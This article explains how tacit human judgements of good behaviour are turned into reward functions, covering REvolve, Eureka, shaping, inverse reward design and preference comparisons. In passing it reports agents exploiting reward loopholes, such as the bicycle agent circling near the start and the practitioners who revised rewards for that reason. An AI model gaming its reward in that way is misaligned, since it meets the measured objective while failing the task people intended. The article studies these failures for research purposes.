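# Turning tacit human judgements of good behaviour into explicit reward functions

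## What a reward function must capture, and why people cannot state it

Reward design means writing a formula or piece of code that defines good behaviour for a machine that learns by trial and error. The formula returns a number, and training changes the machine's behaviour to raise the total. For a board game, the formula can be as short as one point for a win and nothing otherwise. Formulas for driving, walking or picking up a cup are harder to write, because people recognise a good performance at once but mostly cannot say what makes it good. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to address this problem by having language models write candidate formulas as code and having people judge the resulting behaviour.

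### Reinforcement learning, with a car as the example

Reinforcement learning divides a task into time steps. At each step the system receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. For a car, the state might include its speed, its lane position, the gap to the vehicle ahead and a camera image, and an action is a setting of the wheel and pedals. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), a study in which a language model writes the rewards and people judge the driving, used a simulated car with a state of 307,206 numbers and a choice of 66 actions. The *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy, such as 1,000 steps of driving.

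The *reward function* $R$ takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns a single number, $R(s, a)$. Training does not aim at a high reward in any one moment. It aims at a high *return*, the sum over the whole rollout:

$$G = R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because traffic varies and policies involve chance, the goal of training is to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many possible rollouts.

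Suppose a designer gives one point for every metre travelled, subtracts 500 for a collision, and sets $\gamma$ to 1. Car A covers 900 metres smoothly. Car B covers 1,000 metres in the same time, follows other cars closely and brakes hard forty times, but hits nothing. B earns 1,000 points and A earns 900, so training favours B's style, though most passengers would rather ride in A. If the designer subtracts two points for each hard stop, B still scores higher, by 920 to 900, but a three-point penalty puts A ahead by 900 to 880. A passenger may firmly prefer one ride but have no opinion on whether avoiding a hard stop is worth two metres of travel or three.

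Methods for eliciting rewards from people assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the running total of one number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis among its dogmas. If it fails for some kinds of good behaviour, writing reward functions more skilfully will not capture them.

### Knowing more than one can tell

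The classic account of why people cannot state everything they know comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with skills. A cyclist knows how to keep his balance but cannot explain how he does it, and he can keep cycling even if his theory of it is entirely wrong. The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", opens Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

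His explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. People attend to a whole, such as a face or a cricket stroke, while relying on many details they are not attending to. They can say what they are attending to, but they are unsure or ignorant of the details. Turning their attention to the details disrupts the whole. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

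Judging a drive is closer to recognising a face than to riding a bicycle, since the passenger does not have to perform anything. Polanyi thought recognition and skill had the same structure, and his examples of recognition apply to reward design. The British police of his day kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin closest to those he remembered. The police used the resulting composite only as one clue among others. When interrogators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking about. A reward function made of named terms (speed, lane position, smoothness) is much like the police composite, because each term may be right while their sum fails to capture what makes a drive good.

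A formula may still exist, because Polanyi's claim is about what the knower can tell, and he allowed that others may find out more. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and attending to the particulars replaces tacit knowing, to that extent, with explicit inference. Polanyi held that such studies always remain incomplete, because nobody acquires a skill by learning its fragments; the learner must also discover the knack of coordinating them. But that argument is about human pupils, whereas a reward function only has to give higher totals to better rollouts, and the training procedure finds the coordination. Whether a formula of manageable length can score driving this way is an open question that Polanyi's argument does not settle.

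Tacit knowledge is only one reason people fail to write good rewards. Sometimes they can state a criterion but have no way to measure it. "Do not frighten cyclists" is a clear instruction, but a car has no sensor for a cyclist's fear. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the designer knows which variables the environment makes available. They defend this assumption for driving by pointing to speedometers, odometers and vision models, which measure much of what matters to a passenger but far from all of it.

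Organisations faced the measurement problem long before robot designers did. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. Everybody understood the goal, but the company measured it by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid, and new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr attributes such cases partly to managers' fondness for simple, quantifiable standards and partly to some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. In basketball, for example, the statistics include a player's points but largely omit his passes to better-placed teammates. A reward function is open to the same error, and its limits are stricter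 because it can count only what it receives as a variable.

People may also disagree. One passenger wants to arrive quickly and another wants to read without feeling sick, and each could recognise the right ride with complete confidence. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that modern organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme that looks inconsistent may reflect this. A reward function has to reduce the conflict to one number per moment, so it must adopt some weighting, even if that is an average that each person would reject. It matters which problem a designer has, because better sensors do nothing to resolve a disagreement, and asking people to explain themselves at greater length does little to capture a tacit criterion.

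### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the choice of a reward function into a well-defined search. Their interest was in animals, whose inborn rewards evolution has shaped because they helped ancestors to reproduce. Given a learner, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, they asked which reward function leads the learner to the highest fitness on average. Hazra and colleagues write the problem as a tuple $\langle M, \mathcal{R}, \pi, F \rangle$:

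- $M = (S, A, T)$ is the world model: the set of states $S$, the set of actions $A$, and the transition function $T$, which governs what state follows each action.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of all reward functions, each of them a rule $R: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$ from a state and an action to a real number.
- $\pi$ is the policy, and it brings the learning procedure into the problem: $\pi(R)$ is the policy that results from training on $R$.
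- $F$ is the fitness function, which takes a finished rollout and returns a score for its quality.

The solution is the reward function whose trained policy has the highest expected fitness:

$$R^* = \underset{R \in \mathcal{R}}{\arg\max} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Theta_{\pi(R)}} \big[ F(\theta) \big]$$

Here $\theta$ is one rollout, $\Theta_{\pi(R)}$ is the distribution of rollouts that the policy $\pi(R)$ produces, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. In practice a designer picks a candidate $R$, trains a policy on it, runs the policy, averages the rollouts' scores under $F$, then tries another candidate. Training searches for behaviour that earns a high return under a fixed $R$, and this search is nested inside the designer's search for an $R$ that gives high fitness. The outer search takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own training run.

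Reward and fitness are easy to confuse because both are numbers that measure goodness. The learner receives reward step by step and uses it to shape its behaviour. Fitness measures the finished behaviour, and in this formulation the learner never receives it. Singh and colleagues showed in a small simulation that the best reward need not be a copy of the fitness measure.

In one experiment, researchers placed an agent on a six-by-six grid with barriers for 75,000 time steps, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them beat the best reward function that depended on hunger alone. The best overall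 gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for not being hungry. Every function that beat the hunger-only ones penalised thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, the difference between the best function's two negative values. Some functions that gave more weight to drinking kept the agent from getting thirsty but left it poorly fed.

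The agent had a finite life and a simple learning rule, and a small direct penalty for thirst helped it learn to drink sooner. With unlimited experience, it could have learned from hunger alone that drinking was useful. The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the goal, so a person who knows exactly what behaviour she wants may still write a poor reward for producing it.

### Judging what nobody can specify

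The formal statement assumes that $F$ exists, and in simulation benchmarks it usually does. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system in which a language model writes reward code, scored each candidate with a fitness formula that came with the task. Hazra and colleagues object that this leads to a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", because designers who could write a good fitness measure for driving could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

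The circularity is weak where success is easy to check, and strong where the quality of the behaviour is itself tacit, as with a considerate driver or a natural walk. The hungry agent had an exact and trivial fitness measure, yet finding a good reward for it still took a search through thousands of candidates. Fitness on the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks that Ma and colleagues used is just success or failure, which anyone can write in a line, but rewarding only success gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. Hazra and colleagues name dexterous manipulation alongside driving as a case where the problem is acute, but the objective in their own manipulation task is to open a door within 400 steps, which is easy to check. The circularity applies there only if people also care how the hand opens the door.

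For the tacit cases, people's judgements can take the place of a formula for $F$. Someone who could never write down what makes a drive good can watch two drives and say which was better. Kerr mentions telling a neighbour's boy that he will get five dollars for cutting the lawn after an inspection, and nobody defines a well-cut lawn first. Polanyi made a related point about teaching: definitions of external things must in the end rest on pointing at instances, and the pupil has to bridge the gap by an effort of intelligence. When people judge rollouts, they are pointing at instances, and a search procedure has to bridge the gap.

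This helps much more with tacit criteria than with the other difficulties. Suppose a judge marks a rollout down because the car passed too close to a cyclist. If the simulator supplies no variable for that distance, no reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ can penalise the manoeuvre, however many people object. Fitness can therefore depend on things a person notices that the reward function does not receive as input. People may also still disagree about what is good, so someone has to decide whose judgements enter the score. Judges can assess only behaviour that some policy has already produced, so the search depends on candidates good enough to be worth comparing.

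A neural network can learn to predict human judgements and supply the reward for training, so nobody has to write a formula. The case for an explicit reward function is that people can read it, edit it and reuse it to train another policy. Hazra and colleagues claim that this makes reward code better suited to safety-critical uses such as driving. Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand turning an object to a target position. The total reward is 0.5 times a rotation term, plus 0.3 times a term for keeping a fingertip near the object, minus 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty" that starts once the object spins faster than 0.5. These weights are easy to change, but the effect of the penalty is harder to see. As printed, it contains a decaying exponential, so it is close to 1 just above the threshold and falls to about 0.08 at a speed of 1.0. It therefore punishes slightly fast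 spinning much more than very fast spinning, which a reader would miss without working through the line. Experiments are needed to show how far readable code lets people foresee and correct what a trained policy does.

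## Writing a reward by hand

To write a reward by hand, people usually list what matters, give each item a formula, and take a weighted sum of the results. Each named term in the sum is a *reward component*. Hazra and colleagues followed published practice to build such a reward for their simulated car, so that they could compare it with the rewards their language model wrote.

### Four terms for driving

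At each time step the expert reward is

$$R = c_{\text{pos}}\, r_{\text{pos}} + c_{\text{speed}}\, r_{\text{speed}} + c_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + c_{\text{smooth}}\, r_{\text{smooth}}$$

where each $c$ is a weight and each $r$ is a component:

- Position: $r_{\text{pos}} = e^{-0.2(d^2 - 0.25)}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest waypoint on the route. This gives about 1.05 on the waypoint itself, 1 at half a metre and 0.47 at two metres.
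- Speed: $r_{\text{speed}} = 1$ if the speed $v$ is between 9 and 10.5 metres per second, $-(9 - v)/9$ if the car is slower, and $-(v - 10.5)/v$ if it is faster.
- Obstacle distance: $r_{\text{dist}} = 0.5$ if the nearest object ahead is at least 6 metres away, and $-(6 - x)/6$ if it is at a shorter distance $x$.
- Steering smoothness: $r_{\text{smooth}} = -0.5$ times the standard deviation of the last four steering actions.

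Each formula is easy to read and encourages sensible driving, but the trade-offs between them are much less obvious. Equal weights do not give the components equal influence, because the components vary over different ranges. With all four weights at 0.25, a car half a metre from its waypoint, on a clear road, doing 10 metres per second with steady steering, earns 0.625 per step. If the steering values are in the simulator's own units, which run from −0.8 to 0.8, weaving by swinging the wheel between 8 degrees left and 8 degrees right at every step lowers the reward by 0.025 per step. Dropping from 9 to 8.9 metres per second lowers it by about 0.25, ten times as much. Few passengers would consider the small drop in speed worse than the weaving, and the four formulas could be written without anyone deciding that it was.

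None of the terms covers braking. A gentle stop keeps a car below 9 metres per second for longer than a hard stop does, so this reward would penalise the gentle stop more.

To choose the weights, Hazra and colleagues trained a car on each of 17 settings and scored the results with a fitness formula whose top mark is 1. Equal weights scored 0.603, and only three of the other 16 settings beat them. Five of the 17 are enough to show how the scores behave:

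| Position | Speed | Obstacle distance | Steering smoothness | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.653 (best) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.603 |
| 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.600 |
| 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.415 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.256 (worst) |

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the best policy, so in theory only the proportions matter. The setting that scored 0.415 has nearly equal proportions, with 21 to 31 per cent on each component, but it scored about a third lower than equal weights. Another setting matched equal weights almost exactly, although it puts less than 5 per cent of the total on speed, which is half of what the fitness formula measures for a car that stays out of trouble. Some of this may be luck in training, since there is only one score per setting and no measure of spread. Even so,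 an expert could not have predicted these scores by thinking about driving. She can justify including a smoothness term and making it a penalty, but she cannot tell from experience whether its weight should be 0.76 or 0.93.

The search result also depends on the fitness formula, which averages a score for speed and a score for staying on the path, with penalties for collisions and for large departures from either. The formula doesn't score steering smoothness, so the winning weight of 0.76 on smoothness reflects how smooth steering affected speed, path and crashes. Someone who wants smooth steering for the passengers' comfort has no particular reason to adopt that weight. The formula's own weights, a half for speed and a half for path, are just as hard to justify by introspection.

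### Shaping: hints that leave the task alone

Some terms in a reward exist only to help the policy learn. An untrained policy learns little from a reward for success alone, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

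Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. She then adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The best policy under $R'$ is also the best under $R$. To see why, add up the extra terms over a rollout of $n$ steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

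$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a rollout ends, shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to its return. All rollouts from the same start shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

Suppose a robot starts at A, has to pass through B, and earns 10 on reaching the goal G, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The direct route returns $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move from A to B. The direct route now returns $3 + 9 = 12$, but moving back and forth between A and B forever returns $3 + 0.81 \times 3 + 0.81^2 \times 3 + \dots \approx 15.8$, so the best policy never reaches the goal. If she instead gives B a potential of 3, and A and G a potential of 0, the move from A to B earns 2.7 and the move back loses 3. A round trip then returns $2.7 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0$. The direct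 route returns $2.7 + 0.9 \times (10 - 3) = 9$, the same as without any bonus, but the robot now gets a reward on its first move.

Without further assumptions about the environment, the condition is also necessary, because any other kind of added term may make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to terms that were not differences of potentials.

The guarantee covers only the best policy. A poor potential can slow learning, and a learner that stops early may still end up with a different policy. In effect, the potential is a first guess at how promising each state is. For several common algorithms, a learner that starts with those guesses as its value estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward.

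The expert driving reward does not have this form. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which gives the value of $\Phi$ as reward at each step, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in $\Phi$. The position term is direct, since it rewards the car at every step for being near a waypoint. That is reasonable if the designer wants the car near its waypoints as an end in itself. The same goes for smooth steering, which she includes to change how the car drives. The theorem shows how to help a learner towards a goal the designer has already written down, so it is of limited use for tacit criteria like good driving, where the difficulty is writing the goal down.

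### Trial and error

Most designers write a plausible reward function, train an agent on it, look at the resulting behaviour and revise the function. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. Only four reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, and seven had changed the reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole in it. The sample is small, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also reports pervasive trial-and-error design, as well as common flaws, in the published driving rewards it reviews.

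A designer who works this way tests each candidate reward with whatever learning algorithm she is using. Booth and colleagues asked whether the chosen reward suits the task or only that algorithm. They call a reward *overfit* to a learning set-up if some other reward does worse with that set-up but better on average across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

They used a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world from Singh and colleagues, shortened to lives of 200 steps. A reward function again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by the total number of well-fed steps over all of training. They then changed one setting and repeated the training and ranking.

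The rankings barely agreed, with Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.04 and 0.12. One function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 well-fed steps with a discount rate of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a rate of 0.8. Comparing four algorithms on 107 functions gave τ values from −0.08 to 0.25. One function produced about 232,000 well-fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another.

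Two features of the set-up probably enlarge the effect. Counting well-fed steps over the whole of training penalises a reward that the agent learns from slowly, even if the final policy is good. The discount rate also helps determine which policy is best, so changing it can change the task as well as the learner. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, does not change the task, but τ was still only 0.11 for the learning rate. The weights in the driving table come from one learning algorithm, so they may suit that algorithm but work poorly with another.

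Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, spend an hour on the same task. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten with the best agents earned a bonus. The plain reward, one point for each step without hunger, would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97 per cent added shaping terms. The best policy under 25 of the 30 final rewards solved the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but this fell to 14 when they were in opposite corners.

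Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. That figure depends on a lenient test, which counts a participant as overfitting if any earlier attempt beat the final choice with any one of three standard algorithms, by a margin equivalent to four well-fed steps per 200-step episode. The finding about invalid rewards is stronger because it does not depend on how well any particular algorithm learns.

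Many rewards were invalid because the participants who wrote them misunderstood what the numbers are for. Most participants (83 per cent) graded the four states from best to worst. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This is a fairly sensible ranking of how pleasant the states are, but used as a reward it makes standing at the water and drinking for ever the best policy. The agent collects 0.3 a step there, whereas a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. Only about 30 per cent of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time.

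This matters for eliciting tacit judgements because people with relevant training answered sincerely and competently but still misunderstood the task. They judged individual moments, when the algorithm needed numbers whose totals ranked whole runs correctly. The study covers one small grid world where the true measure of success was known in advance, which is rarely the case in driving.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

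If designers make mistakes, a machine might do better not to take the written reward literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward as evidence about what the designer meant. They assume that the designer tested it in a training environment, where it produced good behaviour. The reward may omit or wrongly score anything that environment did not contain.

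Their rewards are weighted sums, as in the driving example. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intended and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature (time on grass, time on dirt and so on) in the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$. The chance that she writes $\tilde w$ grows with how good that behaviour is by her real standard:

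$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

The number $\beta$ expresses how competent a designer she is. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible intention:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the probability of that intention before anyone sees the written reward. The divisor $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without it, an intention under which all behaviour scores highly would look likely whichever reward the designer wrote.

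Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test maps contain only grass, dirt and targets. The real world also contains lava, but she never thought about it, so her reward doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava. A robot that uses the formula learns a good deal about grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was before. This is because her maps have no lava, so the amount of lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward she writes. The weight on lava then drops out of both the exponential and the divisor, and its probability distribution doesn't change. To plan cautiously, the robot samples plausible weights and picks the route with the best worst case. Some of those weights penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it.

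In simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained on maps of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and tested on maps with 5 per cent lava. Their robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. The task was much harder for both robots when the designer based her reward on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot's inference was harder because the labels are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers. It had to find weights that matched the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about them.

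A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. It would steer round an unexpected pot of gold just as it steers round lava, so the researchers suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. The method must solve planning problems during inference, which is feasible on a small grid but hard for a car with a camera. It can recover the designer's intention only if some weighted sum of its features at least approximates that intention. The experiments involved no human designers, and the researchers supplied the faulty rewards themselves. Their model of error also leaves out systematic bias.

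Booth and colleagues present their results as support for the approach, and the results do partly support it. At least 11 of their 30 participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones, which is roughly the pattern that inverse reward design assumes. But the participants knew that the corners would vary, so they had some warning of the hard layouts. Another five wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts. Grading states instead of totals is also a systematic bias, so a robot that assumed a roughly competent designer would draw the wrong conclusion from the resulting reward.

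### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

Better weights and better inference help only if a suitable reward function exists. The rewards so far are meant to be *Markov*, meaning that they depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on how the agent got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such a reward can express. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of rollouts, where a ranking may leave some pairs unordered. For each, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

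A small driving example shows how this happens. A road has two stretches, and on each the car can keep to the left or the right of its lane. A passenger is happy with either side as long as the car stays on it, and dislikes switching. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for left and right on the first stretch, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those on the second, with any discount already included. The two steady drives earn $l_1 + l_2$ and $r_1 + r_2$. The two switching drives earn $l_1 + r_2$ and $r_1 + l_2$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the two steady drives cannot both beat the two switching ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as a task that a Markov reward cannot capture for a related reason, which is that if two policies are both optimal, any mixture of their actions is optimal too. A Markov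 reward also cannot make random play the only optimal policy, which a designer might want in rock-paper-scissors.

Some of the counterexamples are less troubling. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes a designer who cares what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can separate two policies that differ only there, but people watching rollouts could not tell them apart either. Other counterexamples depend on how much the designer demands. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues show that no reward makes exactly those three tie for best, but a reward can easily rank all three above the fourth.

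For environments with finitely many states and actions, Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or show that none exists. Someone still has to specify the acceptable policies or the ranking, and listing every state is infeasible for a car that drives using cameras.

Designers get round the limit by putting some history into the state. If the state records which side the car kept to on the first stretch, a penalty for switching becomes an ordinary Markov reward. The expert driving reward similarly measures smoothness from the last four steering actions. But the policy that Hazra and colleagues trained receives the current steering angle, five other sensor readings and the last four camera frames, so it has to infer from the images the steering history for which the reward penalises the car.

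## Asking people to judge behaviour

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what its author wanted. People also reveal what they want when they pick the better of two videos, take hold of a robot's arm and move it, or switch the machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can interpret all of these in the same way, as choices that carry information about the reward because the person could have chosen differently.

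### Answers as choices

Interpreting a choice requires the set of options $\mathcal{C}$ that the person had and a *grounding* $\psi$, which translates each option into a rollout. The grounding is needed because a reward function can score a rollout but not a sentence or the press of a button. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

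Here $r$ gives the total reward of a rollout. As in inverse reward design, $\beta$ stands for the person's competence, and Bayes' rule turns her choice into a belief about $r$. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at very high values she always chooses the best option.

| What the person does | Options she had | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two rollouts | The two rollouts | The rollout she picked |
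| Demonstrates the task | Every rollout she could have produced | The rollout she produced |
| Pushes the robot as it moves | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that fits the setting | All rollouts that satisfy the words, equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes a rollout | +1 or −1 | For +1, the robot's rollout; for −1, the one she had expected |
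| Switches the robot off | Off, or leaving it alone | The rollout so far, followed by standing still |

A comparison rules out some possible rewards. In the earlier example, car A covered 900 metres smoothly and car B covered 1,000 metres with forty hard stops. If the reward is metres travelled minus a penalty $p$ for each hard stop, and a passenger reliably prefers A, then $900 > 1{,}000 - 40p$, so $p$ is above 2.5 but could still be 3 or 300. To answer, she has to watch two clips, which last 30 to 40 seconds each in the driving study by Hazra and colleagues. Her answer carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if she can also declare a tie.

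A demonstration provides much more information than a comparison, because the demonstrated rollout is assumed to be better than every alternative. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If two paths both reach the goal, comparing them can show that the person wants the robot to keep off the rug, but not that she wants it to reach the goal. A demonstration shows both. But people have to be able to perform the task. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) points out that even experts struggle to operate a robot with many joints, and that what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate. The robot also has to guess which alternatives were available to the person. If it overestimates what she could have done, it will mistake her clumsiness for a preference.

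Physical corrections take little effort and address the moment that bothered the person. However, the robot must estimate how much a push should change the rest of its path, and people can't physically correct behaviour they only see on video, such as a car's driving.

Free text can give a reason and mention things that none of the clips contain, but its weak point is grounding, which means working out which behaviours the words describe. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies the instruction "Do not go into the water". Jeon and colleagues therefore have the robot consider what else the person might have said. It can then infer that she doesn't want it to stay still, because she would have told it to. This works when people agree on which rollouts satisfy the instruction, as they do for water. "Drive more considerately" is much harder, because nobody can list the rollouts that count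 as considerate.

Evaluators can tick aspects on a prepared list in seconds, and researchers can count the ticks across people. But the list limits evaluators to the criteria its writer chose, so it will omit any criterion that nobody has put into words. Jeon and colleagues suggest a form of feedback that avoids this, in which a person picks the part of a rollout she liked best. She would show where the driving was good without having to name what made it good.

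Jeon and colleagues ran simulations in which the robot could choose what to ask for. They found that demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot knew little, and that comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) also combine the two in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. They consider comparisons alone very inefficient and good demonstrations hard to get.

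### Comparisons against ratings

A rating can give more information than a comparison, but people may not apply the scale consistently. Ratings of 8 and 3 show which of two drives is better and by how much, and 20 drives need only 20 ratings, whereas comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons. However, Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how it did relative to their expectations. If raters do the same, a drive rated 7 in the first training round, when others crash, may be rated 4 once they have seen better ones. A search that ranked candidates from different rounds by these ratings would unfairly favour the early ones. People also use scales differently from one another, and Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons partly to reduce this individual bias.

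Absolute scores cause a related problem in recent robotics. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model on more than a million recordings. They could label progress in a successful demonstration as rising steadily from 0 to 1, but this does not work for failed attempts, where progress may go up and down. They therefore added comparisons that ranked a success above a failure at the same task, and a recording above a version of itself that runs partly backwards. The resulting model ranked rollouts 14 per cent better on average than earlier models. But the researchers generated these comparisons automatically, so the labels mostly record whether the robot succeeded and hardly address whether it moved well.

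Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is. A passenger who slightly prefers A and one who was terrified by B give the same answer. Scoring methods can recover some of this information from how consistently people choose, but only if people are sometimes inconsistent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem. A gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and the safe option pays nothing. Someone who judges outcomes without error always ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Comparisons also leave out the reason for a preference, so some interfaces let people tick boxes or write text to explain their choice.

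### Choosing the next pair

Each comparison provides little information, so the choice of pairs matters. Suppose the penalty $p$ lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. If one drive gains 5 metres for every extra hard stop, the passenger's choice shows whether $p$ is above or below 5, and either answer halves the range. Seven questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to under a tenth of a metre, provided she makes no mistakes. With trade-offs picked at random, the same average precision takes about 250 questions, because most of them test values that earlier answers have already excluded.

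Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, developed a method of this kind for rewards with several weights. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$ and constructs two trajectories, A and B, for the person to compare. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the method looks for the pair that achieves

$$\max_{A,\,B}\; \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(A \mid w)\big],\; \mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(B \mid w)\big] \Big\}$$

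where $P(A \mid w)$ is the chance that a person with weights $w$ picks A. Each expectation is the amount of probability, or *volume*, that one of the answers would remove. The best pair is the one where even the less informative answer removes as much as possible.

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues' method learned the reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories. The number of questions it saves depends on the task, but it needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove at least 95 per cent of the volume that strategy removes. This guarantee assumes that the model of human error is right and that the computation is exact.

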